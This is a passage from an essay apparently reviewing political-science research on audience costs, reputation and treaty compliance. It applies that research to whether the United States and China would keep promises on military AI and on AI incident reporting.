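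Smith had proposed a different explanation in 1998, based on competence. Voters cannot easily tell whether a president is good at foreign policy. But a skilful one would seldom make a threat that he later had to drop, so an empty threat suggests that he misjudged the situation. Voters who remove him want someone more capable, and may care very little about honour. People may also just dislike politicians who say one thing and do another, on foreign policy or anything else.

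These explanations all predict that a president will suffer for an empty threat, but they differ more over broken promises. If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish a broken promise about as much as an empty threat. If they are judging competence, a breach that benefits the country may not hurt the president, and may even impress people, unless he is clumsy enough to get caught and provoke retaliation. If they care about the country's credibility, the prediction is less clear. Voters who want foreign governments to believe American promises should object to a breach, but those who mainly want rivals to fear the United States might not.

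### Measuring the penalty

The historical record is likely to contain few examples of audience costs, because leaders who fear the public's anger will avoid the situations that would provoke it. This selection effect is much like the one in the research on treaties. Michael Tomz, whose work on government debt supports the case for reputation, avoided it by running experiments inside opinion surveys. He presented them in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) as the first direct evidence that audience costs exist.

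*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes one of these experiments in detail. In 2004, a representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. The survey randomly varied the invader's strength, motives and type of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and prosperity. Half of the respondents then read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that he threatened to act but did nothing. In both versions the invader conquered its neighbour, so only the president's conduct differed.

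Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. Tomz measures the audience cost as this difference, which was 16 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 10 to 22. In other experiments, he found that the audience cost rose with the level of military escalation and came partly from concern for the country's reputation.

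Public disapproval can deter leaders only if they expect it, so Tomz and three Stanford students gave almost the same story to members of the British House of Commons in 2006. Of those who read that the prime minister made an empty threat, 59% expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. Only 47 members took part, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but even the low end of the estimate is 19 points.

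Sixteen points of disapproval is a substantial penalty, though respondents were reacting to a short story, with no president on television defending his decision. Trager and Vavreck pointed out that the penalty for backing down is not enough to establish whether a threat is credible, because it must be compared with the political damage of going to war. If a war would lose the president 25 points, he would still do better to back down. They therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. For a promise on AI, the penalty for breaking it would need to be compared with whatever the president expected to gain.

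*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) questioned what the 16 points measure. The president who made an empty threat had both threatened force and failed to keep his word, while the one who stayed out had done neither. Some people object to the threat itself, whatever the president does next. Kertzer and Brutger called this a belligerence cost and separated it experimentally from the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose that 40% of Tomz's respondents would have disapproved of any president who threatened force, including one who followed through. Then 7 of the 16 points would be a penalty for belligerence, and only 9 would be for inconsistency.

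"Decomposing Audience Costs" (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) concludes that the usual audience-cost experiments overstate how much people care about a leader's inconsistency, and that the penalty a leader faces depends on who is in the audience. Hawks tend to mind a president who does not follow through on a threat, while doves tend to mind one who makes threats at all.

Part of Tomz's figure therefore does not apply to an AI agreement, because a president who promises restraint has not threatened anyone. But breaking that promise could itself look belligerent. If a president let software choose targets, doves might punish him for both the broken promise and the belligerence, while hawks would have to weigh their dislike of inconsistency against their liking for the weapon. His loss of support would depend heavily on which group he relied on for votes.

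*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) takes the criticism further and argues that perceived incompetence makes up most of what earlier experiments measured. One of the researchers explained in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so a story about one will prompt disapproval whatever the subject. This conclusion only partly conflicts with Tomz's, since he had said that reputation explained some of the penalty. But it weakens the argument that fear of the public makes leaders keep promises, because an advantageous breach need not look incompetent.

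### Groups with a stake in the agreement

The arguments above treat the public as a single body that reacts to a leader's words. Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) instead distinguishes between the people at home who gain from an international agreement and those who lose. A limit on sulphur emissions, for example, helps people who fish in acidified lakes and costs electricity companies money. In her model, a government deciding whether to comply considers how many votes each group can sway, which she calls electoral leverage, and how much each group knows about what the government is doing. Even a large group cannot punish a breach it cannot detect, so an international body that publishes each country's emissions can improve compliance by informing the voters who want the limit, even if it has no power to impose sanctions.

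Dai illustrated the argument with the European agreements on acid rain. West Germany resisted emission cuts until 1982, when Germans were already alarmed about dying forests and the Greens were winning seats in state parliaments. It then became one of the strongest supporters of cuts. This was a change of policy more than compliance, but the same voters had good reason to check afterwards whether power stations had cut their emissions.

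This mechanism can work even if no one cares about broken promises. The fisherman wants a clean lake and would oppose the pollution with or without a treaty. The treaty adds a standard to judge the government by and, if it includes reporting, the information to do so. Audience costs of this kind can last for decades, because the people who benefit from the agreement keep benefiting.

The same pressure can work against an agreement. Duck of Minerva's *international institutions mobilize* (2013), a post about a working paper by Stephen Chaudoin, points out that the groups that stand to lose matter too. If the electricity companies are better organised than the fishermen, elections may push a government towards breach. Beth Simmons's study of the IMF rule had found democracies less likely to comply, because of popular pressure.

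A limit on military AI would benefit everyone a little by lowering the risk of accidental war, so few people have a strong reason to organise in support of it. But the companies that sell targeting software would know exactly what the limit cost them, and they employ people with the security clearances to see whether the government was observing it. The September agreement on a channel for AI incidents seems somewhat more likely to attract organised support, because banks, hospitals and electricity networks would suffer directly if a government failed to pass on a warning, and they have money and lobbyists. However, the warnings will go from one government to another, so these organisations may never learn that one existed. A published annual count of alerts would at least give them something to check.

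## The argument that neither cost restrains great powers on security

A damaged reputation or an angry public can restrain a government only if someone remembers what it did and holds that against it. Sceptics have looked for this in the records of past crises and mostly failed to find it, but their evidence concerns threats far more than promises. Political scientists working in the archives studied reputation for resolve, and critics of audience costs studied leaders who had threatened to fight. None of them tested whether a government that breaks an arms agreement loses its rivals' trust. The legal scholars among the sceptics do write about treaties, but they rely mainly on reasoning and examples.

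### How rivals explain each other's behaviour

During the Cold War, American strategists commonly believed that a country that backed down in one place would soon face a challenge elsewhere. Mercer tested this belief against a rival theory from social psychology in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996).

A state acquires a reputation only if observers attribute its conduct to its character and expect that character to shape what it does next. Mercer argued that people do this selectively, tending to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. For example, a motorist may decide that a driver who cut in front of her is rude, but that one who let her in was probably stopping anyway.

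Mercer argues that states attribute behavior they welcome to circumstances and behavior they dislike to character. In a crisis, they welcome a rival's retreat, so they attribute it to something such as an unready army rather than a lack of nerve. If the rival stands firm, they see it as stubborn. With allies, they attribute firmness to circumstances and retreats to character. If Mercer is right, a state can gain a reputation for resolve among its enemies but can hardly lose one, and its allies give it little credit for standing firm. He concluded that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for.

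Mercer studied three crises from the decade before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. In the Bosnian crisis, Austria-Hungary annexed the province in 1908. Russia objected but gave way the following March under German pressure. Berlin and Vienna should have expected Russia to give way again if the older theory was right, whereas on Mercer's theory they should have attributed its retreat to the state of its army, which had lost a war with Japan a few years earlier. He judged that his theory explained the crises better.

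Mercer found that leaders did worry about their reputations, but often without good reason. In an essay that Appel (2013) quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, he gives the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who was certain that his country's credibility was at stake when North Korea attacked the South in 1950.

Mercer's reasoning has a different result for promises. A rival should blame a broken promise on the other state's character, because the breach is unwelcome, and that should damage the state's reputation. But the rival should explain away a kept promise, which is welcome, perhaps by assuming that inspectors were watching or that there was nothing to gain by cheating. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing will keep a promise on AI, and that a breach would lower the estimate to 20% while compliance would leave it at 50%. Beijing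 then has a reputation to protect the first time. But once the estimate has fallen to 20%, keeping later promises will not raise it, so Beijing has little reputational reason to keep them. The problem is worst between governments that already think each other dishonest, and the United States and China are not far from that point.

### Judging by power and interests

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion about reputation without relying on psychology. His 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, which preceded his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005), compared two accounts of how leaders decide whether to believe a threat. They might look at what the other side did in the past, or at whether it has the power to carry out the threat now and enough at stake to make that worthwhile.

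Soviet policy on Berlin offered a good test of whether states judge threats by past conduct. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass without acting, and did the same with another he set in 1961. Press used American and British archives to see how officials judged Soviet threats during these years and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If they had gone by past conduct, they would have taken each new threat less seriously. Instead, Soviet credibility grew, as Press expected from the change in the balance of power. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, even though they were not judging Moscow by its record.

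*The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) found the same pattern in German decisions before the Second World War. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. This case comes closer to promise-keeping, since France abandoned Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938 despite a treaty to defend it. The best-known evidence against this finding is Hitler's remark to his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich and they were little worms. But he discussed the weaknesses of the British and French forces in the same speech, so the remark does not show that Munich was the deciding factor in his judgement.

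One difficulty for Press's argument is that leaders cannot observe a rival's interests directly. They may infer those interests partly from the rival's past behavior, in which case reputation already affects how they judge interests. Researchers have since examined this possibility statistically.

If governments judge promises as Press thinks they judge threats, Washington would consider whether Beijing still benefited from a limit on AI and what it could gain by dropping it, and would pay little attention to whether Beijing had honoured its earlier statements on AI. Keeping or breaking its promises would then have little effect on how much Washington trusted Beijing. However, an observer can check a threat against fairly visible things, such as tanks and airfields. It is much harder to see whether a government is secretly letting software choose targets, so its past honesty may be some of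 the best evidence available. Press's findings should therefore apply least well to the promises that are hardest to verify.

### Several reputations instead of one

Keohane used bolt makers and semiconductor exporters to illustrate how a breach in one trade might do damage in another. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that distrust usually spreads much less, because the same government is often reliable under one treaty and unreliable under another. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its NATO bills. UN officials and European governments knew about both records, and each group planned around the one that affected it.

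Downs and Jones argue that the cost of keeping an agreement varies from year to year, and that a government breaks the agreement when the cost exceeds the benefit. Suppose a fishing treaty is worth 2 a year to a government and an alliance is worth 10. In a bad year, each costs 4 to keep. The government will break the fishing treaty and keep the alliance, so an ally who understands this has no reason to worry. If the government broke the alliance instead, its fishing partners should expect it to break the treaty too. Downs and Jones therefore expect a breach to damage trust only in agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the violator values no more highly than the one it broke.

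Downs and Jones illustrate this with an example from Haiti. A small group of Haitian security men stopped American troops from landing at Port-au-Prince, and an American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to U.S. credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he then suggested calling Germany to say that the United States would still defend it, because no German official would have thought Washington valued the two commitments equally.

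Governments sometimes punish a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another, as when the United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights. Downs and Jones do not count this as a reputation cost. If the United States had lost trust in China, it would have protected itself where it was most exposed to Chinese cheating. The threat looks more like an attempt to force a change of policy by choosing whatever would hurt China most.

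Downs and Jones are less sceptical about security than their place in this debate suggests. They think reputation helps compliance most in trade and security, because a shock in either field affects many other agreements. A breach of a serious US-China agreement on military AI could therefore damage the violator's reputation with many other states. Japan or a Gulf state might reason that if Beijing would break an agreement with the United States that Beijing itself valued highly, it would cheat a smaller partner too. But if Beijing had never valued the agreement much, others would learn little from the breach. This could easily be true of a promise as loose as the one made in Shenzhen.

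Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, replied that having several reputations does not make any of them worthless. A state known for honouring trade agreements has a reason to honour the next one, whatever its environmental record. He wrote that reputation "puts a thumb on the scale" and can decide the matter when other considerations are nearly balanced.

In Guzman's own model, observers learn less from a breach when the temptation to break the promise is larger. Suppose other governments expect a state with a good reputation to keep a promise unless it would gain more than 8 units by breaking it, and a state with a bad reputation to keep one unless it would gain more than 3. If the gain is 5, they expect only the state with the bad reputation to break the promise, so a breach would harm a good reputation. If the gain is 20, they expect either state to break it, so they learn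 nothing from a breach and the state's reputation is unharmed. Guzman was defending reputation, but this result supports a good deal of the sceptics' argument about security.

### Governments change, and partners still need each other

Brewster (2009) objects in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that Guzman treats a state like one very long-lived person, although governments make the decisions and can leave the reputational damage to their successors. Even leaders who last a long time may not have expected to. Gerhard Schröder ran Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators thought he would lose in 2002, so he may never have planned eight years ahead. A dictator who fears a revolt may also care about little beyond the next few months.

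Foreign observers also know that governments change. Brewster gives the example of the detention of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged America's reputation for obeying international law. If foreigners blamed George W. Bush's administration, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters who had supported it, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide discretion in wartime, no single president could do much to help.

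A reputation that belongs to the state is awkward for the theory, because a single government can do little to change it and so has little reason to behave well. One that belongs to the current leaders responds to their conduct but may not outlast their time in office. Reputation should work best between these extremes, where a government can still affect how others see the country and expects to still be in office when the consequences arrive.

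Exclusion from future deals, the main penalty in Keohane's argument, also hurts the states that impose it. Downs and Jones imagine oil producers who agree to limit output and to end the deal for ever if anyone cheats. One cheats, and the deal collapses. The cheat later points out that everyone is losing money and proposes starting again. The others have good reason to accept, and a government that foresees this will not take the original threat very seriously.

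Brewster makes a similar point about climate agreements, arguing that shutting a country out of the next treaty because it missed its targets under the last one would harm the climate more than the original breach did. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it needed every leading developer to take part. If China broke a limit on dangerous AI models, the United States might trust China less but still want it in the next agreement, because a limit without China would not cover Chinese models. Washington could demand stronger inspections, which would be a real burden on Beijing but a smaller one than exclusion.

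Brewster's last complaint is about method. In 2002 the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in breach of trade law. One supporter of the reputation theory could say that this made American promises on every subject less believable, and another that it affected only promises about steel and a few other politically sensitive goods. Both could cite Guzman. In a longer article, *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), Brewster concludes that scholars use reputation as an "error term", adjusting its size afterwards to fit whatever a state did. The criticism is fair for single cases, but less so for Tomz's work on debt, because he made predictions about interest rates that could have proved wrong.

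### Compliance that needs no explanation

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that much apparent obedience to international law has nothing to do with the law. States may be doing what suits them, or a stronger state may be forcing a weaker one to comply. States may also be coordinating, like drivers who all keep to one side of the road. Real cooperation, in which each side gives up a short-term gain, occurs mostly between pairs of states that expect to keep dealing with each other.

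Goldsmith and Posner had developed the argument earlier in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), which deals with the unwritten rules that lawyers infer from what states habitually do. The article examines neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and control over coastal waters. In most cases, they found only a coincidence of interest, and they attributed the rest to coercion or to repeated dealings between two states. For example, one supposed rule required navies to spare coastal fishing boats, but Goldsmith and Posner argued that navies did so only when capturing the boats was not worth the trouble.

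The Lima promise on nuclear launches looks like this kind of coincidence of interest. Coercion could also produce compliance on AI, for example if a small country adopted American rules for its data centres because it feared losing access to American chips.

Goldsmith and Posner accept, in a passage that Guzman quotes, that states keep treaties partly because they fear retaliation or "some kind of reputational loss". They are most sceptical of unwritten rules and of agreements among many states. An agreement between the United States and China would be of the kind they trust most, but the injured side's ability to retaliate could explain compliance even if reputation played no part.

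### The search for audience costs in real crises

Tomz measured audience costs by asking people about hypothetical presidents. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for them in international crises since 1945. The most convincing evidence would be a public that did not want to fight but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. If voters already wanted to fight, their anger at a retreat would show only that they disliked the decision not to fight.

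Snyder and Borghard found hardly any evidence of the audience-cost mechanism. Leaders seldom made threats so clear that they could not back down, because they thought it imprudent. Voters cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. When they cared about national honour, they did so whether or not anyone had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats did not seem to reason about democratic politics as the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public was already hawkish.

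Most of these findings also weaken the case that audience costs make leaders keep promises. Voters who judge the policy itself may welcome a breach, as in the example of the televised promise. A president who is vague in a crisis, when a clear threat might bring an immediate gain, will probably be vague at a summit too.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and found none in which audience costs had played a crucial part. For them to have decided a crisis, a government would have had to make a public commitment that left it less able to retreat, and its opponent would have had to notice this and give way because of it. A dozen crises is a small sample, but the research bears directly on the theory because it concerns how governments understood each other at the time.

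If democratic leaders risk more at home by backing down, as Fearon expected, other states should believe their threats more often. Earlier studies seemed to confirm this, because states in disputes with democracies were less likely to respond with military action. In their statistical study *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that these data were unsuitable for testing this, because many of the recorded disputes involved no threat. For instance, a patrol boat's seizure of a fishing vessel could count as a dispute, and if the other side did nothing, that could look like a success for the country that sent the boat.

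One dataset covers about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another and threatened force if it refused. Democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. This is strong evidence against a special democratic advantage, but weaker evidence against audience costs in general. If many autocrats also answer to people who can remove them, as some scholars believe, democracies and autocracies might do equally well even though both face audience costs.

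### Costs that leaders avoid

Supporters of the theory have a good reply to at least some of this, based on the selection effect that Kenneth Schultz described in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) and that Tomz later used experiments to avoid. Suppose that abandoning a threat would cost three presidents 2, 8 and 20 points of approval. The president facing a loss of 20 fights rather than back down. The one facing 8 foresees the danger and never makes a clear threat. Only the president facing 2 makes a threat and then drops it. A historian who studies presidents who backed down will find a penalty of 2 points and conclude that voters hardly care, although the average for the three is 10.

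Schultz's argument may also weaken Downes and Sechser's result. If democratic threats are more believable, some opponents will give way before a democracy has to threaten them, which leaves the more stubborn ones in the data.

Schultz's reply is less effective against Trachtenberg. A leader who avoids making a threat because he fears his voters has probably discussed that fear with someone, and an opponent who gives way because he thinks a president cannot retreat may have discussed that belief too. Such conversations often leave traces in minutes, letters and diaries, even when no one is punished. These fears are absent from the records of a dozen crises, and the possibility that some were too obvious to write down is a weak explanation. Schultz's reply also risks the fault that Brewster found in accounts of reputation, since a supporter could take either the presence or the absence of punished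 leaders as a sign that audience costs work.

The reply can help or hurt the case for compliance. Historians would find no punished president if fear of voters led presidents to keep their promises on AI. They would also find none if presidents avoided the penalty by never promising anything definite, and then did as they liked.

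## Whether governments judge rivals by their past promises

Even if Press is right that officials in a crisis judge a threat by the rival's power and interests, they may have inferred those interests from its past behavior. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argued in *Revisiting Reputation* that anyone who studies only crises will miss this. By the time a crisis begins, officials have already taken into account what the rival did in earlier years, and they spend their meetings on new information such as troop movements.

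They give the example of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, did not expect Britain to fight, because Britain had negotiated its way out of colonial disputes since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. He drew that lesson before the invasion. In the weeks afterwards, Argentine officials kept saying that Britain did not care enough about the islands to fight for them, but hardly mentioned the earlier disputes. A historian who read only the papers from those weeks would conclude that the officials were judging Britain by its interests rather than its past actions. The officials were also wrong about what Britain would do, so a reputation can mislead the government that relies on it.

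### Past retreats and new challenges

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often countries were challenged instead of reading the minutes of meetings. Their data cover 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. In their measure, a country earned a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. They gave this the most weight in the following year and reduced the weight to zero over ten years.

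A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. This comparison accounts for relative power, alliances, distance and how often the country got into disputes. Countries that had only watched the original dispute also seemed to learn from it, although the likelihood of a challenge from them rose by a smaller amount, about 60%. A country's record of yielding still mattered after its leader changed.

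A country that had just backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

These figures cannot show what officials were thinking. A country might yield because its government is divided, and rivals might then exploit that division without caring about the retreat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly addressed this problem by comparing each pair of countries with itself at other times, and they still found the effect. That comparison does not account for temporary weaknesses. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that backing down has no consequences.

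However, the study measures reputation for resolve and leaves open whether the same holds for honesty. The result on territory may be the most useful for AI, because it suggests that observers apply a lesson mainly to similar cases, much as Downs and Jones expected. If that is also true of promises, breaching an agreement on military AI would mainly reduce trust in later promises about military AI, and would have less effect on trust in a tariff deal.

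### What happens to governments that abandon their allies

Research on alliances comes closer to the question of honesty, because an alliance is a promise. Allies failed to act as they had promised in about a quarter of cases between 1816 and 1944, which gives researchers many breaches to study. Major powers were among the more likely to fail.

The political scientist Douglas Gibler (2008) found that leaders who had violated alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances while in office than leaders who had honoured theirs. Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues (2012) argued in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* that governments looking for an ally weigh each candidate's past record along with their own immediate concerns. According to a summary of this research in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, countries with a good record also get better terms.

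But governments make allowances for the circumstances of a breach. According to *How International Reputation Matters*, states are more willing to ally with a country that broke its word in "harder times", when many others were doing the same, than with one that did so when most were keeping theirs. *Previous commitments & future promises*, an analysis of 60 states whose alliances ended before 1950, similarly suggests that others forgave states that had been forced to break their commitments. This fits Guzman's view that observers learn little from a breach in an emergency. Reputation would therefore give an AI agreement less support in a general race, because each government could say that everyone else was racing too.

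Governments also keep allying with countries they do not trust. *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* compares them to investors who hold a risky share but spread the risk. Governments tend to bring unreliable partners into alliances with several members, where one defection does less harm, and they form more alliances overall so that they rely less on those partners.

A government let down by an ally can usually look for another one, though, whereas Washington has no substitute for Beijing.

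### The leader's record and the country's

Brewster had objected that nobody knew whether a bad reputation belongs to a government or stays with the country after that government leaves office. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) tested this in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. They expected observers to hold a leader's record against him personally more when he has more control over policy, because his past conduct then better predicts what the country will do next.

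In an August 2014 experiment, 1,804 Americans read a short scenario about Country A, which was in a territorial dispute with Country B. The scenario varied at random whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge, and how much control the leader had over foreign policy. On average, participants put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 35% when it had backed down before and 80% when it had stood firm.

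That gap of 45 points shrank to about 35 when A had a new leader, so most of the reputation stayed with the country. Keeping the same leader increased the effect of the record by 16 points if he had very little control over policy and by 24 if he had complete control. Renshon and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. The record again had a large effect, moving estimates of Iran's resolve from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader added less this time, 5 points if he had little control and 11 if he had a lot.

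If promises work in the same way, a reputation for keeping them belongs partly to the leader and partly to the country. This is fairly encouraging for the theory that reputation supports compliance. More of China's reputation should attach to Xi personally than if he shared power, but his successor would still inherit most of the damage from a breach.

Observers may also judge a government by its domestic conduct. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* recounts that Ronald Reagan's handling of a strike by American air traffic controllers impressed Soviet officials. Similarly, a foreign ministry might judge another government's promise on AI partly by whether that government enforces AI rules on its own companies.

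### Promises of restraint

Scholars call a promise not to harm or exploit another state an *assurance*. Every threat needs an accompanying assurance. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he will not be shot if he stops. A limit on military AI is an assurance because each side promises not to use an advantage it could have.

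Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) tested what makes assurances believable, using a sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants imagined that they were advising the president in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations once the matter was resolved. Participants also learned that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another island chain with Vietnam. China had kept to that deal in one version of the scenario and had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it in the other.

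Respondents then judged whether China would still challenge American forces in the region if the United States gave way over the islands. On a scale from 0 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more faith in China's restraint, the average was 1.72 when China had broken the Vietnam deal and 2.06 when it had kept it. A good record moved people from mildly doubting China's restraint to thinking it about as likely as not. It also made them roughly 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

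When participants read that China was the stronger side in the region, they took its threat more seriously but its assurance less seriously, since a stronger China could more easily come back with another demand. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threats convincing also make its promises of restraint harder to believe. A country that pulled far ahead in military AI could expect the same difficulty.

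This experiment is a flawed test of promises. In the scenario where China pressed Vietnam, it had gone back on a deal, but it had also behaved more aggressively than in the scenario where it left Vietnam alone. Participants may have been reacting only to the aggression.

### The same buildup, with and without a promise

The political scientist Makito Takei designed an experiment that avoids this problem. In May 2024 he surveyed 1,515 American adults, who read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup sometime in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment, either China's promise of a "peaceful rise" or Japan's policy of military restraint since the Second World War. The buildup was identical in both versions, so any difference between the groups must come from news of the broken promise.

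Takei asked people how likely they would be to believe the country's commitments in future, on a scale from 1 to 4. News of the broken promise lowered the average for China by 0.40 and the share who thought they would probably believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share who thought they would probably believe Japan fell by 5 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant.

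This is the most direct evidence so far that a rival's broken promise of restraint damages trust in it, beyond the damage done by the conduct itself. The test was also fairly hard, because "peaceful rise" is a slogan with no figures in it, there was no crisis, and the United States was only an onlooker. Takei expected Americans to judge Japan less harshly because a stronger Japan helps them and because people tend to excuse conduct by a friend that they would condemn in an outsider.

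The experiment makes the penalty look easier to trigger than it would be in practice, because participants read that the buildup could count as a violation and saw no argument to the contrary. If the United States accused China of breaking the Shenzhen promise on military AI, China could answer that it had never made the promise in those terms.

### Distrust that does not end cooperation

Takei also asked about support for the country's new policy, willingness to work with its government, and trust in that government and in its citizens. News of the broken promise reduced trust in both governments but did not measurably reduce people's willingness to work with either. Takei found no larger effect for China than for Japan on any of these questions. The sample was large enough to detect a modest fall in willingness to cooperate, but could have missed a very small one.

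This is awkward for Keohane's argument, in which a government that breaks a promise is punished by losing cooperation. In the earlier example, a government kept its promise because an 80% chance of losing cooperation worth 15 outweighed a gain of 10. Suppose its partners would instead keep cooperating but insist on inspectors, which the government would count as a loss of 5. The expected loss is then only 4, so the government cheats.

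Distrust can still hurt a government that breaks its promises, because a wary partner protects itself. If Beijing broke one agreement, Washington might sign a second but keep its own autonomous weapons ready to deploy within weeks, which would leave Beijing scarcely safer. Inspectors would also catch a second breach sooner, so there would be less to gain from cheating. Research on unreliable allies found a similar pattern, in which governments kept the partner but changed the terms.

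How much this matters depends on what the two sides are trying to do. A channel for reporting AI incidents needs little trust, because an American official who receives a Chinese warning can check it and loses little by listening. A promise to keep software from choosing targets needs more, because a country that honours it gives up a possible military advantage and may never learn that the other side broke it. Takei's question about working with a government covers both, and people could easily have been thinking of talks and channels when they said yes. A better question would have been whether they would accept a limit on American weapons with no inspectors in China.

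### Do citizens think like officials?

The main doubt about this line of research is whether the participants' answers reveal anything about governments, since they will never negotiate with China.

Renshon and colleagues defend using ordinary citizens as experimental subjects. They cite research in which members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve much as the Israeli public did, and other work where politicians made the same reasoning errors as everyone else. They argue that if officials do differ, it is probably because they reason more carefully and have more at stake, which should make them draw stronger lessons from a country's record. They concede that experiments of this kind are better at showing that an effect exists than at measuring its size.

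Cebul and colleagues separately examined the 296 participants who were over 40 and had a college degree. China's record had about a 25% larger effect on this group's belief in China's assurance than on the full sample's, and about a 50% larger effect on their willingness to resist. This is mildly reassuring, but the group is small and the margins of error are wide. Older graduates are also not much more like national security officials than younger people without degrees are.

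A bigger difference is that officials already know the record. Takei could measure the effect of learning about a broken promise because most Americans had probably never heard of the "peaceful rise". An official who has worked on China for twenty years formed a view of that slogan long ago, and a reminder would not change it. A newly discovered breach might still shock such an official, or only confirm what he or she already believed.

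Real governments have made judgments similar to the participants'. Cebul and colleagues cite Thomas Christensen's conclusion that Mao Zedong stopped believing American promises of restraint once American troops had crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950. After the first Gulf War, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack however far it complied, because "you hit us in the past". Aziz had an obvious motive for saying this whether or not he believed it. In both cases, the evidence against the United States was its use of force rather than a broken promise.

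North Korea's reaction to the 2011 war in Libya is a closer example of a government publicly judging a rival by its treatment of another country. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and in 2011 American aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew him. North Korea's foreign ministry promptly cited Libya as a reason never to disarm. But North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006 and had other strong reasons to keep its weapons, so it may have used Libya mainly to justify keeping them.

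### When reputation matters

Many scholars now ask when reputation matters rather than whether it does. Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed new books on the subject in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2021). They saw the field moving towards agreement that reputation is important in world politics, and attributed much of the progress to work on the conditions under which observers rely on it.

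They also thought that the new research had two large gaps. Most of it still focused on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation, and it covered the situation much more than the psychology of the observer. Two American officials could read the same report of a Chinese breach and react quite differently. One who had thought Beijing 70% likely to keep its word might drop to 40% and demand inspectors. A colleague who started at 10% could not drop much further and would already have wanted inspectors. China's reputation would then depend on which official was judging it.

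The view that a government's record matters only under some conditions fits the evidence better than either the old belief that every retreat destroys credibility or the claim that records are irrelevant. But Brewster's complaint about explanations fitted after the fact still applies unless researchers name the conditions in advance, as Takei did by registering his prediction about rivals and allies before running the survey.

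Evidence is missing on what terms officials would accept in AI agreements. Researchers could use Takei's design with people who have negotiated or verified arms agreements. Half would read about a Chinese military AI system that broke a promise, and half about the same system with no earlier promise. Each would then say what inspections they would require before recommending a new agreement. If the first group required more, breaking the promise would have hurt China more than the conduct alone. If both groups required the same inspections, and asked for more only when the system was more powerful, that would suggest Press is right about promises as well as threats.

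Archives could supply the other half of the evidence. Officials who caught a rival breaking an arms agreement wrote assessments before and after the discovery, then drafted positions for the next round of talks. Those drafts would show whether the officials had changed their demands, and such a change is harder to fake than an expression of anger.

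## What arms control and cyber agreements show about great powers

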